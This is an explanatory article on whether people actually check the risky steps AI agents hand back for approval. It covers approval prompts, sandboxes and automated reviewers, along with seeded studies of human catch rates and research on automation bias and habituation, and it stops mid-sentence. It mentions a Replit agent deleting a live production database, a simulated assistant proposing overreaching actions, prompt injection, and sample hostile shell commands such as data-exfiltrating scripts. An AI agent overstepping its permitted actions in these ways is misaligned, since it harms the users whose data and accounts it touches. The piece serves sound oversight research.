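# Do people check the risky steps that AI agents hand back to them?

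## What does it mean for an agent to hand a step back to a person?

An AI agent is an AI system that works on a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or using websites. Many agents stop before a risky action and hand it back to a person, who either approves it or carries it out. Companies that sell agents describe these hand-backs as human oversight. Whether they provide oversight depends on what the person does next.

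Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to remove an old feature from a web shop. The agent consists of a language model, which writes text, and a program around it that can carry out some of what the model writes. The model requests the shop's source files, and the program returns their contents. One file defines a database table, `legacy_orders`, that no other file mentions. The model then outputs a request to run `DROP TABLE legacy_orders;`, the database command that deletes the table and everything in it. This kind of request is called a tool call. It names a tool, here the command line, and gives the input for that tool. The table is still intact at this point, because the request is only text and the surrounding program determines whether the command runs.

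In one design, called an approval prompt, the program pauses and shows the developer the command with a choice of yes or no. If the developer clicks yes, the program runs the command and returns the database's reply to the model, which moves on to the next step. In another design, called user execution, the agent prints the command and tells the developer to run it. The developer copies it into a terminal window, presses Enter and reports the result.

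Either way, the table is gone, and deleting it may have been a mistake. The database connection might lead to the live shop instead of the test copy, or a yearly tax report kept in another folder might still need the old orders. No one could spot either problem just by reading the command.

Something close to this happened in July 2025, when an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a live production database. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) attributes the deletion to a sandbox that gave the agent write access to production resources during a development task. A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files, networks and accounts an agent can reach. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors, recommends work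 on sandboxing to contain agents' mistakes and treats human oversight as a separate principle of agent safety.

According to Anthropic, permission settings in its coding agent Claude Code determine whether the agent asks before an action, and the sandbox determines what the action can reach once it runs. If the sandbox in the web shop example had cut off the live database, the developer could have lost at most a test table to a careless click. But a sandboxed command in Claude Code can still delete the folder the developer is working in.

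### The forms of hand-back

Approval prompts vary widely in how much they cover. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the person gets a prompt before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. OpenAI set a much higher threshold for Operator, a web-browsing agent released in January 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), the agent should ask for approval before it finalizes a significant action, such as submitting an order or sending an email, but the clicking and typing that lead up to the order need no approval. OpenAI folded Operator into ChatGPT in July 2025 and kept the confirmations. The cloud browser in ChatGPT Work, a product from July 2026, also asks before actions that may be hard to undo or that create a financial, legal or account commitment. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* advises users to check the website, the recipient, the item,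 the date, any price or account change, and the action itself before they confirm. Permission to visit a website is a separate setting, so a user who always allows a site still gets the confirmation before a consequential action there, according to MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, built two kinds of hand-back into Bedrock Agents, a service for companies that make their own agents. AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* explains them with an assistant that books time off. Under "user confirmation", the employee sees the proposed request and chooses Confirm or Reject, and the agent submits it if the employee confirms. Under "return of control", the agent only prepares the request. The company's application then shows the employee the number of days and the start date in an editable form,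 and submits the final version. In AWS's example, an employee notices that the leave starts on a Sunday and changes the date.

If a person edits a request after the agent has checked it, the check may no longer apply. For example, an agent might check a request for three days against a balance of five, and the employee might then change the three to 100. Only the application's own validation can then stop the request.

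The name "return of control" can also mislead, because control goes back to the developer's software and no person need be involved. AWS's *Return control to the agent developer* gives the example of an agent that needs a weather forecast for Seattle. The agent returns the name of the weather function and its inputs, the application fetches the forecast and sends it back without anyone reviewing it, and the agent suggests indoor activities. Return of control hands a step to a person only if the developer adds a screen for one. AWS closed Bedrock Agents to new customers on July 30, 2026, but its successor, AgentCore, has an equivalent in which the agent pauses and passes the function call to the customer's code.

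Claude Code's strictest blocks can lead to user execution. Since August 2026, most new sessions have started in auto mode, in which a second AI model approves or blocks risky actions in the user's place. The user can lift many of the blocks by naming the action and what makes it dangerous. For example, "You can force-push" is too vague to lift a block on overwriting a shared branch of code; the user has to name the branch. Anthropic's default rules also block the deletion of stored resources that the agent did not create and the user did not name, which would plausibly cover `legacy_orders`. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) also describes "hard denies", which the user cannot lift by writing anything, for actions such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who still wants such an action can either leave auto mode, which brings back the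 approval prompt, or run the command personally.

When the obstacle is a password, the person may take over the agent's browser. OpenAI trained Operator to request a takeover for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs (the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors), and it says Operator doesn't collect or screenshot what the user types during a takeover. The ChatGPT Work browser at first had no takeover option, so tasks stopped at sign-in pages and payments. On August 25, 2026, OpenAI added a sign-in form. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* reports that the user types the password, which OpenAI says the model never sees, but that the signed-in session stays open afterwards on a computer at OpenAI. The person therefore still hands over access to the account.

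A person can also approve a whole plan at once. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the project and writes a proposal, and it normally cannot edit the source code until the user accepts. The user may accept and review each edit individually, accept and continue in auto mode, or send the plan back for changes. With auto mode, one approval replaces dozens of later ones, and the user gives it before seeing any of the commands that will carry out the plan. A developer may approve a plan to "remove the unused order tables" because it is exactly what they want, and the agent may then remove tables from the wrong database.

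Two of Operator's other safeguards are borderline cases of handing a step back. On email and financial sites, OpenAI required "watch mode", in which the user supervises continuously but has no particular step to approve. Operator also declined some tasks, including banking transactions, which left the user to do the entire task without even a command to copy.

### How common hand-backs are

Wang and colleagues catalogued 21 widely used coding, computer-use and enterprise agents as of April 2026. Fifteen had approval prompts for individual actions, 16 let users set boundaries such as permitted folders or networks, and 14 let them write rules in advance. Most systems combined several of these. The researchers worked from public documentation, engineering blogs, system cards and incident reports. Two of them independently classified a fifth of the material, and one classified the rest while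 the other spot-checked the work. The counts cover the features vendors offer, but not how often users see a prompt or how they respond.

Wang and colleagues argue from these numbers that human participation is indispensable, since companies working independently all adopted it. But wide adoption is weak evidence that the participation works. A company may add a prompt because it catches errors, or because it is easy to build and leaves the decision with the customer. The survey's finding that no deployed system relied on an AI model alone to judge whether an action was safe became outdated four months later, when Anthropic made its automated reviewer the default.

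In their comparison of mechanisms, Wang and colleagues rate approval prompts high on security because each sensitive action needs explicit consent. They also rate them high on burden, since a single task such as reworking a login module can produce dozens of prompts, and they expect this burden to turn users into "OK-button machines". The security rating assumes that users check each action before approving it. If users approve without checking, the prompts don't protect them from bad commands, and the rating should be lower. Wang and colleagues ran no user studies, so their paper doesn't show how often this happens.

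### Why designers stop the agent

The most obvious reason for handing a step back is that some actions can't be undone. AWS's assistant looks up a leave balance without asking, because a mistaken lookup does no harm and the agent can repeat it. AWS requires confirmation before the assistant books, changes or cancels leave, because those actions alter a database. Anthropic's list of blocked actions includes mass deletion in cloud storage and the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session.

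Other steps need authority that the agent lacks. If a developer asks an agent to "clean up the old orders", even a more capable model could not tell whether to archive the table or destroy it, because the developer never said. Authority also matters because an agent reads web pages and files written by strangers, and some of them contain instructions meant to hijack it, an attack known as prompt injection. AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function* recommends confirmation as a safeguard against this attack, since the person at the screen can say whether the instruction was theirs.

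Takeover is for steps that involve secrets, such as the sign-in form. Another reason to hand back a step is to make a person responsible for it. AWS lists compliance among the benefits of return of control, because regulated industries may have to show that a human oversaw the decision. Anthropic makes this transfer of responsibility explicit in Claude Code's bypass mode, which turns off nearly all prompts and checks. The first time a user starts an interactive session in this mode, a dialog asks them to accept responsibility for what the agent does without permission checks. The program closes if they decline. Once they accept, Claude Code saves the answer and doesn't show the dialog again.

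Not all of these purposes require the person to check the step. A takeover keeps a password from the model even if the user types it without looking at the page. A click creates a record of consent whether or not anyone read the request. But handing back a step protects against a mistaken or hijacked agent only if the person checks what the agent is doing.

### What counts as checking

Checking, or verification, means looking at a proposed step in a way that could reveal that it is wrong, and being ready to refuse it. This requires the person to notice the request, understand what the step would do, compare that effect with what they wanted, and be able to refuse.

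A person can answer a prompt with a keystroke while barely noticing it. In Claude Code, Shift+Tab normally switches between permission modes, but it approves a plan if one is awaiting approval. Anthropic has allowed for inattention in another case. When the agent tries to delete a critical folder in auto mode, the terminal prompt counts down for two minutes, and the program denies the deletion if nobody responds.

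Understanding is harder, because a command's text may not determine its effect. For example, `rm -rf "$DIR"/*` deletes everything inside the folder that the variable `DIR` names, but if `DIR` is empty, it deletes from the root of the file system. A developer could read the command correctly and still not know which would happen. `DROP TABLE legacy_orders;` is easier to read, but the developer also needs to know which database it will run on.

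A person who understands what a step will do must still check whether it is what they intended. AWS gives the example of an employee who only wanted to find out whether they could take three days off. The confirmation box is accurate and clear, but the employee should choose Reject because they never meant to file a request. Nothing on the screen shows this, so the employee has to remember what they originally wanted.

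Finally, the person must be able to refuse in practice. Most prompts have a button for refusing, but a person may lack the authority to overrule the agent or may see no other way to finish the work. In user execution, the person refuses by not running the command, and the task then stalls until someone finds another way to do it. The controls can also fail. The MacStories reviewer sometimes could not take over the ChatGPT browser when asked to, because the interface had frozen.

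Since all four conditions must hold, small lapses multiply. Write *N* for noticing, *U* for understanding, *C* for a comparison that exposes the problem, and *R* for refusing. The chance that a person verifies and stops a dangerous step is then

P(N) × P(U given N) × P(C given N and U) × P(R given N, U and C).

If every factor is 0.9, the product is about 0.66, so people who do well at each stage would still let about a third of the dangerous steps through.

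### How researchers score a reviewer

The catch rate is the share of dangerous steps that a reviewer, human or automated, refuses. It isn't enough on its own, because a reviewer that refuses everything has a catch rate of 100 percent, so researchers also count false alarms, the harmless steps that a reviewer refuses. When dangerous steps are rare, even a low false-alarm rate means that most refused steps are harmless. For example, if an agent proposes 1,000 steps, two of them dangerous, a reviewer that catches half of the dangerous steps and refuses 3 percent of the rest stops one dangerous step and about 30 harmless ones.

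Records of ordinary use cannot supply a catch rate because nobody knows which of the approved steps were dangerous. A user who approves nearly everything may be careless, or may have an agent that rarely proposes anything bad. A seeded test avoids this problem by placing a known bad step among ordinary ones. Anthropic ran one with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused it 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6 percent. The same method works for user execution, except that the person catches the bad step by never running the command.

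## How often do people catch a dangerous step when asked to approve it?

Claude Code users accept 93 percent of the permission prompts they see, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). Anthropic repeated the figure in May in *How we contain Claude across products*, adding that the more approvals users see, the less attention they pay to each. In August, the company put the figure at 97 percent. It granted that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argued that so high a rate suggests many users click through by reflex.

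A high approval rate is poor evidence that users approve prompts without checking them, though many may well do so. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect checker would refuse only that one and still approve 99.9 percent of prompts, which is more than Anthropic's users do.

A little algebra shows why the rate is so uninformative. Write *p* for the share of prompts that are dangerous, *c* for the catch rate and *f* for the rate of false alarms. Then

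approval rate = *p* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*)

If 0.1 percent of commands are dangerous (*p* = 0.001) and users refuse 3 percent of harmless ones (*f* = 0.03), a user who catches every dangerous command approves 96.9 percent of prompts, and a user who catches none approves 97.0 percent. Their approval rates can't show which user is which, because even a small difference in how often they refuse harmless commands would outweigh that 0.1-point gap.

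When dangerous commands are rare, an approval rate mostly measures how often people turn down harmless ones. They may do so for many reasons unrelated to safety, such as the agent misunderstanding the task or the developer preferring another approach. If refusals fell from 7 percent to 3 percent between the two reports, users may have grown careless, or the agent may have become better at proposing what they wanted.

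Nobody knows what share of commands are dangerous. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 actions by agents that the company's customers had built on its models, and Claude judged 0.8 percent of them to be irreversible. Some irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer, aren't necessarily dangerous. The sample also includes many actions that would never trigger an approval prompt, so the share among prompts could be higher. If 0.8 percent of prompts were dangerous, a perfect checker would still approve 99.2 percent of prompts.

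Anthropic's better argument is that users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. So people do push back when the agent shows them something they care about. But a plan also gives them far more to disagree with than a single command does, and plans are meant to draw out some disagreement about how to do the work. The difference is consistent with people skimming permission requests, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous ones they approve.

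Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 percent also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than developers who didn't. Like approval rates, these self-reports don't show how often people catch a dangerous step. Three seeded tests published in August 2026 did measure this, and their results differed widely.

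### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic hired its 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. The swapped prompt appeared partway through each session, and 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. Because the sample is large, the margin of error is only about two percentage points either way, so any serious doubts are about the study's setting and design.

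The catch rate also fell as sessions went on. Testers who met the dangerous command early refused it about 17 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent for testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts. This is the first quantitative evidence for Anthropic's claim that attention falls as approvals accumulate, a claim that approval rates alone could not support.

Each tester met only one dangerous command, however, so the drop comes from comparing different people at different points, not the same people as they tire. Testers who click quickly get through more prompts than those who read, so they may have been more likely to reach the fiftieth prompt. If so, they would make up more of the late group, and this would explain part of the drop. Anthropic does not report how it chose when to make the swap. If it chose at random, this problem mostly goes away.

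Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused ordinary prompts, so the experiment has no false-alarm rate. Someone who refuses 3 percent of prompts at random will refuse about 3 percent of the dangerous ones. If the testers refused ordinary commands about as often as Claude Code users do, which is 3 percent of the time, then the people who caught 17 percent of dangerous commands early on could sometimes tell them from ordinary ones. The people who caught 5 percent after 50 prompts did little better than chance. This comparison is rough because the 3 percent comes from different people doing different work.

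The 13.6 percent average could mean that about one tester in seven reads every command and the rest read none, or that everyone reads about one command in seven. The experiment can't distinguish between these because it tested each person only once. Choosing the right reviewers would help an employer in the first case but not in the second. In March, Anthropic wrote that its automated reviewer was arguably a step backward for anyone who manually approves every action with care. The August experiment doesn't show how many people do that.

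The setting may have made the testers look less careful than developers at work. They didn't have their own project to protect, so a tester might reasonably have approved a command that would wipe a database after reading it and assuming the study's database was disposable. The vendor recorded only the answer, so that tester counts the same as someone who never looked at the screen. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which gave them a reason to be careful that a developer working alone doesn't have. It's hard to say which effect is larger.

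It is also unclear how much the testers knew about commands. The text of the August post calls them paid professional testers, while the caption on Anthropic's chart calls them paid developers. Professional testers may not be fluent in the command line. Anthropic also published none of the planted commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was.

Finally, Anthropic had an interest in the result, because a low human score made its switch from approval prompts to an automated reviewer look better. It released the experiment in the post that announced the switch, and the reviewer blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Using an outside vendor gives some protection against a miscount. But the score also depends on which commands the testers saw, how many ordinary prompts came before them, and what the testers believed they were there to do. A company that commissions a study has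 a say in all of these.

### A one-minute game

Alex Wauters built a browser game in which the player supervises an AI coding agent for 60 seconds. scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?* describes the player as the last line of defense, whose task is to tell dangerous commands from benign ones under time pressure. The player approves or denies commands one at a time. Some are routine, such as `git status`, which lists the files that have changed. Others are threats, such as `cat ~/.aws/credentials`, which prints the keys to a cloud account. The player loses points for approving a threat or blocking a safe command, and the game freezes for a couple of seconds after a mistake.

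*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, from scalex.dev, reports results from a game in which people decided whether to approve an AI agent's commands. People played more than 40,000 times and made about 409,000 decisions. About 34 percent of the commands were threats, and the average player caught 66.3 percent of them, nearly five times the rate in Anthropic's experiment.

Players missed some types of dangerous command about three times as often as others. They missed 11.7 percent of obviously destructive commands, such as `rm -rf /`, which tries to delete everything on the machine, and 23.8 percent of commands that make a lasting change to the system, for example by adding a scheduled job. They missed 33.4 percent of commands that send data out or run unfamiliar code, and 35.0 percent of commands that reach beyond the project, such as the one that prints cloud keys.

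Players did worst on `npm run analyze`, which 64.7 percent approved. npm is a tool for JavaScript projects, and `npm run` followed by a name runs the script listed under that name in the project's settings file. In the game, the "analyze" script measured the program's size and also sent the output to an outside server. The full script appeared in the agent's history just above the prompt, so players could read it without opening a file. Two similar traps, `npm run setup` and `npm run deploy`, had approval rates of 48.0 and 44.9 percent. Players missed the three attacks disguised by familiar script names 52.5 percent of the time, against 28.4 percent for other attacks of the same kind.

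Players also blocked many harmless commands. Forty-five percent refused `rm -rf dist/`, which developers routinely run to delete the files from the last build. It looks much like `rm -rf /`, so some of the players' success with destructive commands may come from refusing anything that starts with `rm -rf`. Fifty-nine percent refused a command that pointed npm at the company's own internal server, and 43 percent refused one that freed a network port by stopping the program using it. Wauters gives these three as examples but reports no overall false-alarm rate. Without one, the 66.3 percent is hard to interpret, because a player who denied commands by coin toss would catch half the threats.

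Players caught every threat in 35.2 percent of runs, but in only 20.8 percent did they also block no more than one safe command in five. In 7 percent, they approved everything. An average run had only about ten commands, three or four of them threats, so some players would catch every threat by luck. If everyone had the same 66.3 percent chance of catching each threat, 29 percent of players would catch all the threats in a run with three, and 19 percent would in a run with four. The actual figure of 35.2 percent is a little higher, and more people approved everything than luck would predict, so some players were probably more careful than others throughout.

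Wauters also looked for fatigue. Miss rates fell over the first few commands of a run and rose again toward the end, but Wauters notes that players may have been rushing to fit in a few more commands before time ran out. The game lasted only a minute, so it provides little evidence about how well people check the fiftieth prompt of a working day.

The data have other weaknesses. Wauters had no control over who played, and many players came from Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. The same person could play many times, and a few people skipped the game and sent invented scores straight to the server, including one for reviewing 465 commands in 60 seconds. The labels are also debatable. Players were most divided on `cat ~/.zshrc`, which prints the user's command-line settings, with 45.9 percent approving it. Approval leaks passwords if the developer stores them in that file and is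 harmless otherwise, but players can't tell from the game which case applies.

### Supervising a personal assistant

Both of those tests used commands that only a programmer would understand. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 US residents who don't work in software, using requests in plain English. They supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for what the user had asked, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond the request, which Yan calls overreach. For example, the assistant offered to buy a $25 lounge pass, to read the user's private messages and to permanently delete an old work timesheet.

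Yan compared three ways of giving permission. In the every-action group, 34 people allowed or denied each of the 18 actions. They blocked 59.6 percent of the overreaching actions and 5.9 percent of the necessary ones. They spent about eight seconds on each decision, enough time to read a line such as "Add $12 travel insurance to your trip."

In the auto-review group, an AI model screened the actions first. It let eight necessary actions run without a prompt and sent the other ten, including all seven overreach actions, to each of the 44 participants for approval. Participants blocked 53.9 percent of the overreach actions. This was slightly less than in the every-action group, but a difference this small could easily be chance with groups of this size. Necessary actions went ahead 96.9 percent of the time, including the eight that ran without a prompt. Participants refused about 11 percent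 of the necessary actions they were asked to approve.

The 35 people in the rules group wrote their own policy before the day began. For each of four categories (spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information), they chose whether the assistant could go ahead, had to ask first, or could never do it. This group blocked 97 of 245 overreaching actions, or 39.6 percent, the lowest rate of any group. After adjustment, Yan estimates that the rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than in the every-action group, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 8.1 to 32.1 points. The adjusted gap with the auto-review group was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons.

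The rules let so much through because most of them only required the assistant to ask first. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Under the "ask" rules, participants were prompted about 199 overreach actions and approved 133. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, so participants had personally approved nine in ten of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked every overreach action in that category without blocking any necessary ones, since no necessary action that day involved private data. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. Of the 23 who chose "ask", 17 later let the assistant read their private messages.

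It is unclear why people in the rules group approved so much more at the prompt. Someone who had chosen "never" for a category saw no prompts in it, so the people who did see prompts may already have been more permissive. That can't be the whole explanation, because the 39.6 percent already includes everything the "never" rules blocked. Perhaps writing a policy made people feel safe. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, and those in the rules group felt no less in control even though they blocked less. Some of them also contradicted their answers to a questionnaire they took before the task. They had said the assistant should never do certain things on its own initiative, but when it later asked to do 56 of those things, they approved 24.

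Random assignment left only 16 usable participants in the rules group, so Yan recruited 19 more for that group alone. Counting only the original 16, the gap between the rules group and the every-action group was 25.0 points, so the later recruits did not produce the result.

A more basic problem is that some of the overreach was welcome. Thirty of the 34 people in the every-action group let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight. They probably didn't all fail to check, since they may have read the request and liked the idea. Excluding the airport call raises that group's catch rate from about 60 to 68 percent. Only 7 of the 34 let the assistant announce publicly that they were traveling, and most of the remaining actions were each approved by about a third of the group. Someone who approved $12 of travel insurance may have overlooked that they never asked for it, or may have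 wanted it. Saying yes also carried little risk because no real money or messages were involved.

### Comparing the three tests

| Test | Who took part | Share of requests that were bad | Catch rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One prompt per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| scalex.dev | Self-selected players, over 40,000 runs | About 34% | 66.3% | No overall rate; 43 to 59% for three harmless commands |
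| Yan, every action | 34 people outside software | 39% (7 of 18) | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| Yan, auto-review | 44 people outside software | 70% of prompts (7 of 10) | 53.9% | 3.1% of all necessary actions |
| Yan, own rules | 35 people outside software | 52% of prompts (199 of 381) | 39.6%, including blocks by rule | At least 2.9% of all necessary actions |

People caught the smallest share of bad requests where those requests were rarest. This fits the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss a target more often when targets seldom appear. But the tests also differed in many other ways, so the table can't show whether rarity was the cause.

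One difference is what people thought they were doing. Wauters's players were looking for threats because that was the aim of the game. Yan told participants that their job was to make decisions as the assistant acted, as if supervising a new employee. Anthropic's testers were there to code, and the prompts interrupted them. People who have not been warned do badly in other settings too. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 participants realistic jobs to do with an AI agent, such as picking the best candidate from a set of résumés, without mentioning that an attacker had compromised the agent. Only 8.6 percent noticed an attack, and 2.7 percent identified it correctly. That study had no approval prompts and its attacks were subtler than a plainly dangerous command, but it suggests that a lack of warning could explain much of Anthropic's low figure.

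People in Yan's groups did not catch more overreach when it was more common. It made up 39 percent of the prompts in the every-action group and 70 percent in the auto-review group. Both shares are far above one in 1,000, so the comparison is weak evidence about what happens when months can pass between dangerous requests.

Lack of knowledge probably isn't the main reason for the 14 percent catch rate in Anthropic's test. Players in the game caught 88 percent of obviously destructive commands, the category closest to Anthropic's "clearly dangerous" ones. The players may have known more about commands than the testers did, and Anthropic's commands may have included less obvious threats than a wiped disk, but a gap this large is hard to explain by skill alone. Most of the testers who approved a dangerous command could perhaps have recognized the danger if someone had asked them to look for it.

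The catch rates in the game and in Yan's every-action group were similar, at 66 and 60 percent, but they don't indicate equal performance. The players were under time pressure, and they blocked some harmless commands about half the time. Yan's participants had no time limit and refused few of the actions they needed, but they were judging requests that a sensible person might want to grant.

Of the three, Anthropic's experiment is most like ordinary development work, because participants see one bad command among many harmless ones, without warning. Its figure of 13.6 percent is therefore the best available estimate for coding work, though the rate could be much higher or lower when people are protecting their own projects. A company could measure this by planting fake dangerous commands that do no harm among the prompts its developers see during normal work, then counting how many of the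 fakes and how many ordinary requests they refuse.

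## Why do people stop reading the requests?

Inattention probably explains much of the low catch rate in Anthropic's experiment, but inattention has several causes. Alberdi et al. (2009), who reviewed the errors people make with computer support, argue that terms like "over-reliance" reflect a misunderstanding of these causes and can lead to remedies that don't work. A developer who approves a command without reading it may assume the agent has already checked it, may barely notice an approval prompt that has appeared 60 times that day, may have stopped expecting danger, or may have decided that reading is a waste of time. A redesigned prompt might help developers who no longer notice it but not those who have chosen not to read it.

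### Leaving the check to the machine

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept what an automated system proposes instead of checking it themselves. They make a commission error when they follow a wrong recommendation, such as when a developer approves a bad command. They make an omission error when they miss a problem because the system didn't warn them, such as when an agent asks before deleting a table but overwrites a backup file without asking, and the developer doesn't notice.

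The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the classic experiment on both in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes how 80 students each completed eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction six times. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

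Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, or 41 percent. Students without an aid missed an average of 0.18 of the same six events, or 3 percent. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65 percent of the time, even though the correct reading was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six wrong instructions.

The students underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing that about 82 percent of its instructions were correct when the true figure was 94 percent, so blind faith in the aid doesn't explain their errors. But those who said the aid let them offload responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that Skitka compared this to social loafing, the tendency to try less hard in a group than alone. People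 clap more quietly in a crowd, for example, and they may also try less hard when the other member of the group is a computer.

The aid still improved performance overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, against 83.7 for those without it. An organization that counted only total errors would therefore keep the aid, and it would be right to if all the gauges mattered equally. Coding agents are different, because one wrongly approved deletion can do more harm than hundreds of correct approvals make up for.

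Professional pilots did no better in a related simulation, in which they received a false message that an engine was on fire. The researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Aviation Today reports that nearly all of them shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running.

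Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on such lapses and traced them to attention. People monitor an automated system poorly when they have other tasks to do by hand, because those tasks compete for the same attention. This happens to experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't prevent it. They also say that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Their account fits Anthropic's experiment, in which the prompts competed with a coding task.

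"Cannot prevent" is slightly too strong, because extra training reduced commission errors in one of Skitka's own follow-up studies. In that study, 144 students did a shorter version of the flight task, some alone and some in pairs. Students who had learned beforehand about commission and omission errors and how to avoid them followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students with the normal training. The extra training cut commission errors by about a third, though the students still followed 43 percent of the wrong instructions. It made no difference to omission errors. Telling students that they must verify every instruction, adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen, and adding a second crew member had no reliable effect.

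In the flight task, one glance at a gauge would have exposed the aid's mistake. A developer who sees `DROP TABLE legacy_orders;` can't check it at a glance and must find out which database the agent is connected to. On the other hand, an approval prompt stops the agent until the developer answers, while the simulated flight never paused. Because of these differences, we can't use the 65 percent figure to predict how often developers approve bad commands. The experiment does show that people can fail to look at evidence in front of them even when they know a system makes mistakes.

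### Seeing the same box again

People pay less attention to a signal that keeps appearing in the same form. This effect, called habituation, sets in quickly. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned the brains of people looking at computer security warnings. Activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and fell further with each repetition.

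In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and other members of the same group then followed the process over a five-day working week. They scanned the brains of 15 people and tracked their eye movements at the same time each day. Each day the participants saw 20 warnings that never changed, four times each, and 20 others whose appearance varied. Every image stayed up for three seconds, and participants rated how severe each warning was. The researchers also mixed in ordinary software screens, including 20 new ones each day. The new screens served as a baseline, because tiredness would have reduced participants' response to them too.

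As the warnings were repeated, participants' brains responded less to them and their eyes rested on fewer places on the image, an average of 9.1 on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline. Vance and colleagues explain this with a theory that the brain builds a model of a stimulus the first time it appears and compares later ones with it. If a later stimulus seems to match, the brain relies on the model and the person looks less.

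Someone who recognizes a familiar warning needs fewer looks to know what it says, so a fall of about a fifth in eye fixations doesn't mean that people stopped reading. Looking less is reasonable when the warning is always the same, but in an approval prompt the command changes while the box around it stays the same. In an experiment included in Vance and colleagues' review of earlier work, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (2013) tested this by showing people the same dialog box many times in quick succession and then changing the message. Only 14 percent noticed immediately. The setup was much like that of Anthropic's test, though the similarity between this figure and Anthropic's 13.6 percent is a coincidence.

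Vance and colleagues also ran a three-week field experiment, because looking at 260 images a day in a scanner is very different from normal computer use. Participants installed apps on their phones and saw fewer than five permission warnings a day on average, yet they heeded the warnings less and less over the three weeks. Heavy users of coding agents can see as many prompts in a few minutes as these participants saw in a day.

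The field experiment also gives the best evidence that people stop reading partly because the warnings always look the same. Compliance fell much more slowly among participants whose warnings kept changing in appearance. BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018) reports that participants complied with the changing warnings 20 percent more of the time. These warnings involved the same decisions as the ordinary ones, so participants had no better reason to read them. If people had ignored the ordinary warnings only because they judged them useless, a new color or a jiggle should have made little difference.

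Developers often use "approval fatigue" for any decline in the care people give each request as requests accumulate. Habituation is only one possible cause. A person may also be tired or in a hurry to finish. The drop in catch rate during Anthropic's sessions could have any of these causes. A seeded test could distinguish habituation from tiredness by changing the look of the prompt late in a session, which should make habituated reviewers pay more attention but have no such effect on exhausted ones.

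### When danger is rare

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated the low-prevalence effect in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005). They asked people to look for tools among overlapping objects in images that resembled airport baggage X-rays. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16 percent when one image in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. In the last case, people were quicker to conclude that an image contained no tool, although the tools were no harder to see.

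This effect can appear even in people who are trying hard, since looking for the target was the participants' only task. It should be at least as strong at an approval prompt, where dangerous requests may be much rarer than one in a hundred and the user has other work to do. Users also get little feedback. A developer who approves a command that leaks a password may not find out for months, and until then will remember it as another harmless approval. But Wolfe's percentages don't apply to commands, because reading a line of text is a different skill from searching a cluttered image.

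Some of this shift is what probability theory recommends. By Bayes' rule,

odds of danger after reading = odds of danger before reading × strength of the evidence

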